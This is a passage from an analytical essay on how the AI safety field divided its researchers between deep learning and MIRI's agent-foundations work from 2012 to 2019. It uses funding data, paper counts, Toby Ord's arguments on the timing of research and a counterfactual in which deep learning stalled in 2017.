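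The actual shares are the least certain numbers in the table. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put the field's spending in 2014 at $1.75 million, nearly all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. The institute worked mostly on broad strategy, and MIRI's technical agenda put little emphasis on deep learning. By the end of 2016, spending had reached about $6.6 million a year. MIRI had seven research fellows, three of whom had moved to machine learning. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain together had 0.5 to 1.5. Roughly seven to nine people at these four groups were therefore working on machine learning safety, about two thirds of the groups' researchers but 14 to 30 percent of a field of 30 to 50. Most of DeepMind's hires had arrived at the very end of the year.

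The field took on deep learning mostly by growing. MIRI was still the largest technical group in 2016, and people who had never worked on agent foundations did much of the new work. The model holds the field's size fixed, so it overstates what MIRI would have had to give up.

The best evidence for 2019 is a count of papers. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* lists 73 technical papers that year from safety-focused organisations. The largest contributors to technical work were Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre, the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI. All but the Future of Humanity Institute mainly studied systems that learn. But MIRI was keeping most of its results private, so the count understates work on agent foundations.

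Counting forum posts along with papers gives a different impression. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) sorted about 3,200 papers and forum posts into five groups by the similarity of their text. The largest group, with 988 items, was on the foundations of alignment, and another 593 items were on systems such as language models that turn an input into an output. A handful of people wrote much of the work on foundations, including Stuart Armstrong, who had 154 items in the collection. These counts don't measure effort, since a forum post can take an afternoon and a paper on training a network may take a team a year.

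### Where the three years differ

In 2012 the field's deep learning share was below even the lowest share in the table. The gap was one or two people in a field of 20, or five if the high estimate of *p* is right and early work on networks was as valuable as agent foundations. In 2016 the actual share was within the warranted range under every set of assumptions except the one least favorable to early deep learning work. Under that one, the warranted share was at most 20 percent, so only the lower estimates of the actual share fit. By 2019 the share may have been higher than was warranted under some assumptions. If so, a defender of agent foundations could have complained that too many people were moving to deep learning and that MIRI was right to do something else. The stronger complaint about 2019 is that few people worked on language models, but this model does not cover how the field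 divided its deep learning effort.

Small errors in the share of staff assigned to deep learning do little harm. If the two kinds of work are equally valuable, dividing the staff poorly does as much harm as having a smaller staff, divided perfectly. In a field of 20 people in 2012, a *p* of 25 percent justifies putting five of them on deep learning. Assigning four instead is equivalent to losing less than 1 percent of the staff, assigning two is equivalent to losing 9 percent, and assigning one is equivalent to losing 20 percent. Most of the harm therefore comes from having almost nobody on deep learning, and a field that had assigned two people would have avoided much of it without a precise forecast.

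A moderate share is also fairly safe when people disagree about *p*. Putting 20 percent of the field on deep learning in 2016 would have been as bad as losing about 4 percent of its staff, as judged by a sceptic whose *p* was 10 percent, or 20 percent, as judged by an enthusiast whose *p* was 50 percent. Putting half the field on it would have been ideal to the enthusiast, but as bad as losing about 31 percent of the staff to the sceptic.

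In each year, the choice of *p* and the relative value of the two kinds of work change the answer by similar amounts. For 2012, raising *p* from the low value to the high one multiplies the share by five, and cutting the value of deep learning work to a quarter divides the share by three or four. Knowing that deep learning succeeded tempts people to choose the high *p* for 2012, which turns a shortfall of one person into a shortfall of five. That knowledge is much less useful for judging whether a paper about the networks of 2012 would have helped anyone in 2026.

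### When early work loses its value

The model treats each year separately, but work done in 2012 may be worth much less, or much more, by the time anyone needs it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compared people thinking about distant threats to people with poor eyesight, who can make out an object's shape only when it is close. Early research may address the wrong danger or take the wrong approach. Other people might have done the same research anyway, or later tools might make it much easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

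Ord's argument covers all specific research on distant risks, including MIRI's, so it doesn't by itself excuse ignoring neural networks in 2012. If all this research loses nine tenths of its value, the best way to divide effort within it stays the same. The argument would be an excuse only if deep learning research lost value faster than the rest.

Early safety work on deep learning was probably worth less than agent foundations in some ways. Techniques made for one generation of networks often failed to suit the next, and technology companies had their own reasons to do some of the work, as Szegedy's discovery at Google showed, while hardly anyone else would have done MIRI's mathematics. But MIRI's mathematics was more likely to be the wrong approach altogether. If deep learning work was worth a tenth as much as agent foundations, a *p* of 25 percent would have justified giving it only 3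 percent of the field's effort, or less than one person in 20.

Ord also gave reasons to start some work early. Changing direction helps more the sooner it happens. Skills last for years, new recruits bring in further recruits, and some research has many steps that must be done in order. He guessed that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work. He added that some specialist research is worth doing early because it shows which parts of a risk to concentrate on, or because it earns academics' respect.

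Both of those exceptions applied to neural networks in 2012. Nobody knew whether safety work on them was worth a tenth as much as agent foundations or just as much. For someone with a *p* of 25 percent, the lower value would justify 3 percent of the effort and the higher value 25 percent. The easiest way to find out was to have somebody try. MIRI (2016) hoped its machine learning programme would show, among other things, whether early safety work on such systems was tractable. One or two people could have begun the same investigation in 2013.

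MIRI's programme also shows why a group might devote more effort to deep learning than its forecast alone would suggest. According to a participant in the forum discussion *MIRI update and fundraising case*, the programme assumed a fairly pessimistic case, in which general AI arrived soon and its methods were not much more principled than deep learning. There would then be little time for other safety research, so work already done would matter more. In the model, this urgency raises *b*. MIRI put about half its researchers on the programme, and it could justify that even if it thought the pessimistic case was less than 50 percent likely.

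### The years it takes to train people

A doctorate takes about five years, so a student who started in 2012 would have finished in 2017. A field that waited for AlphaGo before recruiting students would have had its first new graduates in 2021, after GPT-3.

Suppose that in 2012 a forecaster gives deep learning a 15 percent chance of succeeding, and expects that figure to either rise to 55 percent or fall to 5 over the next five years. The forecaster must think the rise has one chance in five, since one fifth of 55 plus four fifths of 5 is 15. If work on each method would be equally valuable should that method succeed, a field of 20 needs three people on deep learning in 2012, and either 11 or one in 2017. If it has trained only three and the estimate rises, it will be eight people short for several years. If it has trained six and the estimate falls, five of them will have to find other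 work, but someone who knows statistics and programming can move to most rival methods fairly easily. It therefore makes sense to train more than the three people needed in 2012.

The main risk of a slow project is that AI arrives before the project produces results. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gave about a one in five chance that AI would transform the world within five years, so a project that takes five years still keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. This risk was an even weaker reason not to train students in 2012, when the median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's poll gave only a 10 percent chance of human-level machines by 2022.

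### If deep learning had stalled in 2017

In a hypothetical history, neural networks stop improving in 2017. Larger ones translate no better, and the language model OpenAI trains in 2019 produces fluent nonsense at every size. By 2026 the most capable systems descend from Lake's program for learning handwritten characters. Everything people wrote up to the end of 2016 is the same as in the actual history.

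Critics in that world would have different targets. They would accuse Amodei, Christiano and their co-authors of following a fashion, and ask why anyone thought a cleaning robot trained by trial and error was a guide to general AI. Karnofsky would face harsher criticism. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history of the field, Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, including a single $30 million grant to OpenAI in March. Critics would also hold his forecast against him, although an event with a 10 percent chance usually doesn't happen.

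If deep learning had stalled, MIRI would look much wiser. Critics might fault it for putting half its researchers on machine learning in 2016, but they would praise it for letting the programme lapse a year later. Yudkowsky's 2013 remark that neural networks had "lost" would seem prophetic, and people would credit Marcus with foreseeing the stall. Few would remember Legg's blog, and nobody would ask why MIRI had no one working on neural networks in 2012.

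If deep learning had failed, the warranted shares would be the same, because they depend only on what people knew at each date. A field of 20 should still have had one or two people on neural networks in 2013, even though they would have spent several years on a method that failed. Ord wrote that a researcher whose early work turns out to be misdirected can't be faulted for lacking omniscience, but can be faulted for being "unnecessarily at the mercy of bad luck". By that standard, a field with nobody on deep learning in 2013 was taking a needless risk whether or not the method later succeeded, and a field with everyone on it in 2016 would have been taking one too.

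Some of the criticisms in earlier sections would apply even if deep learning had stalled. MIRI would still have had little chance of building a safe AI before a whole industry built an unsafe one, and it would still have neglected learning theory. But nobody would claim that the field should have known neural networks would win.

Testing the criticisms of what the field did in 2019 requires imagining a stall in 2020, with GPT-3 no better than GPT-2. A stall in 2017 would remove the evidence from GPT-2 that people had by 2019. If the stall had come in 2020, donors would still have been unable to judge most of MIRI's research, and the field would still have had reason to run more experiments on language models in 2019, because that reason didn't depend on scaling. But far fewer people would now agree that a large part of the field should have moved to language models that year.
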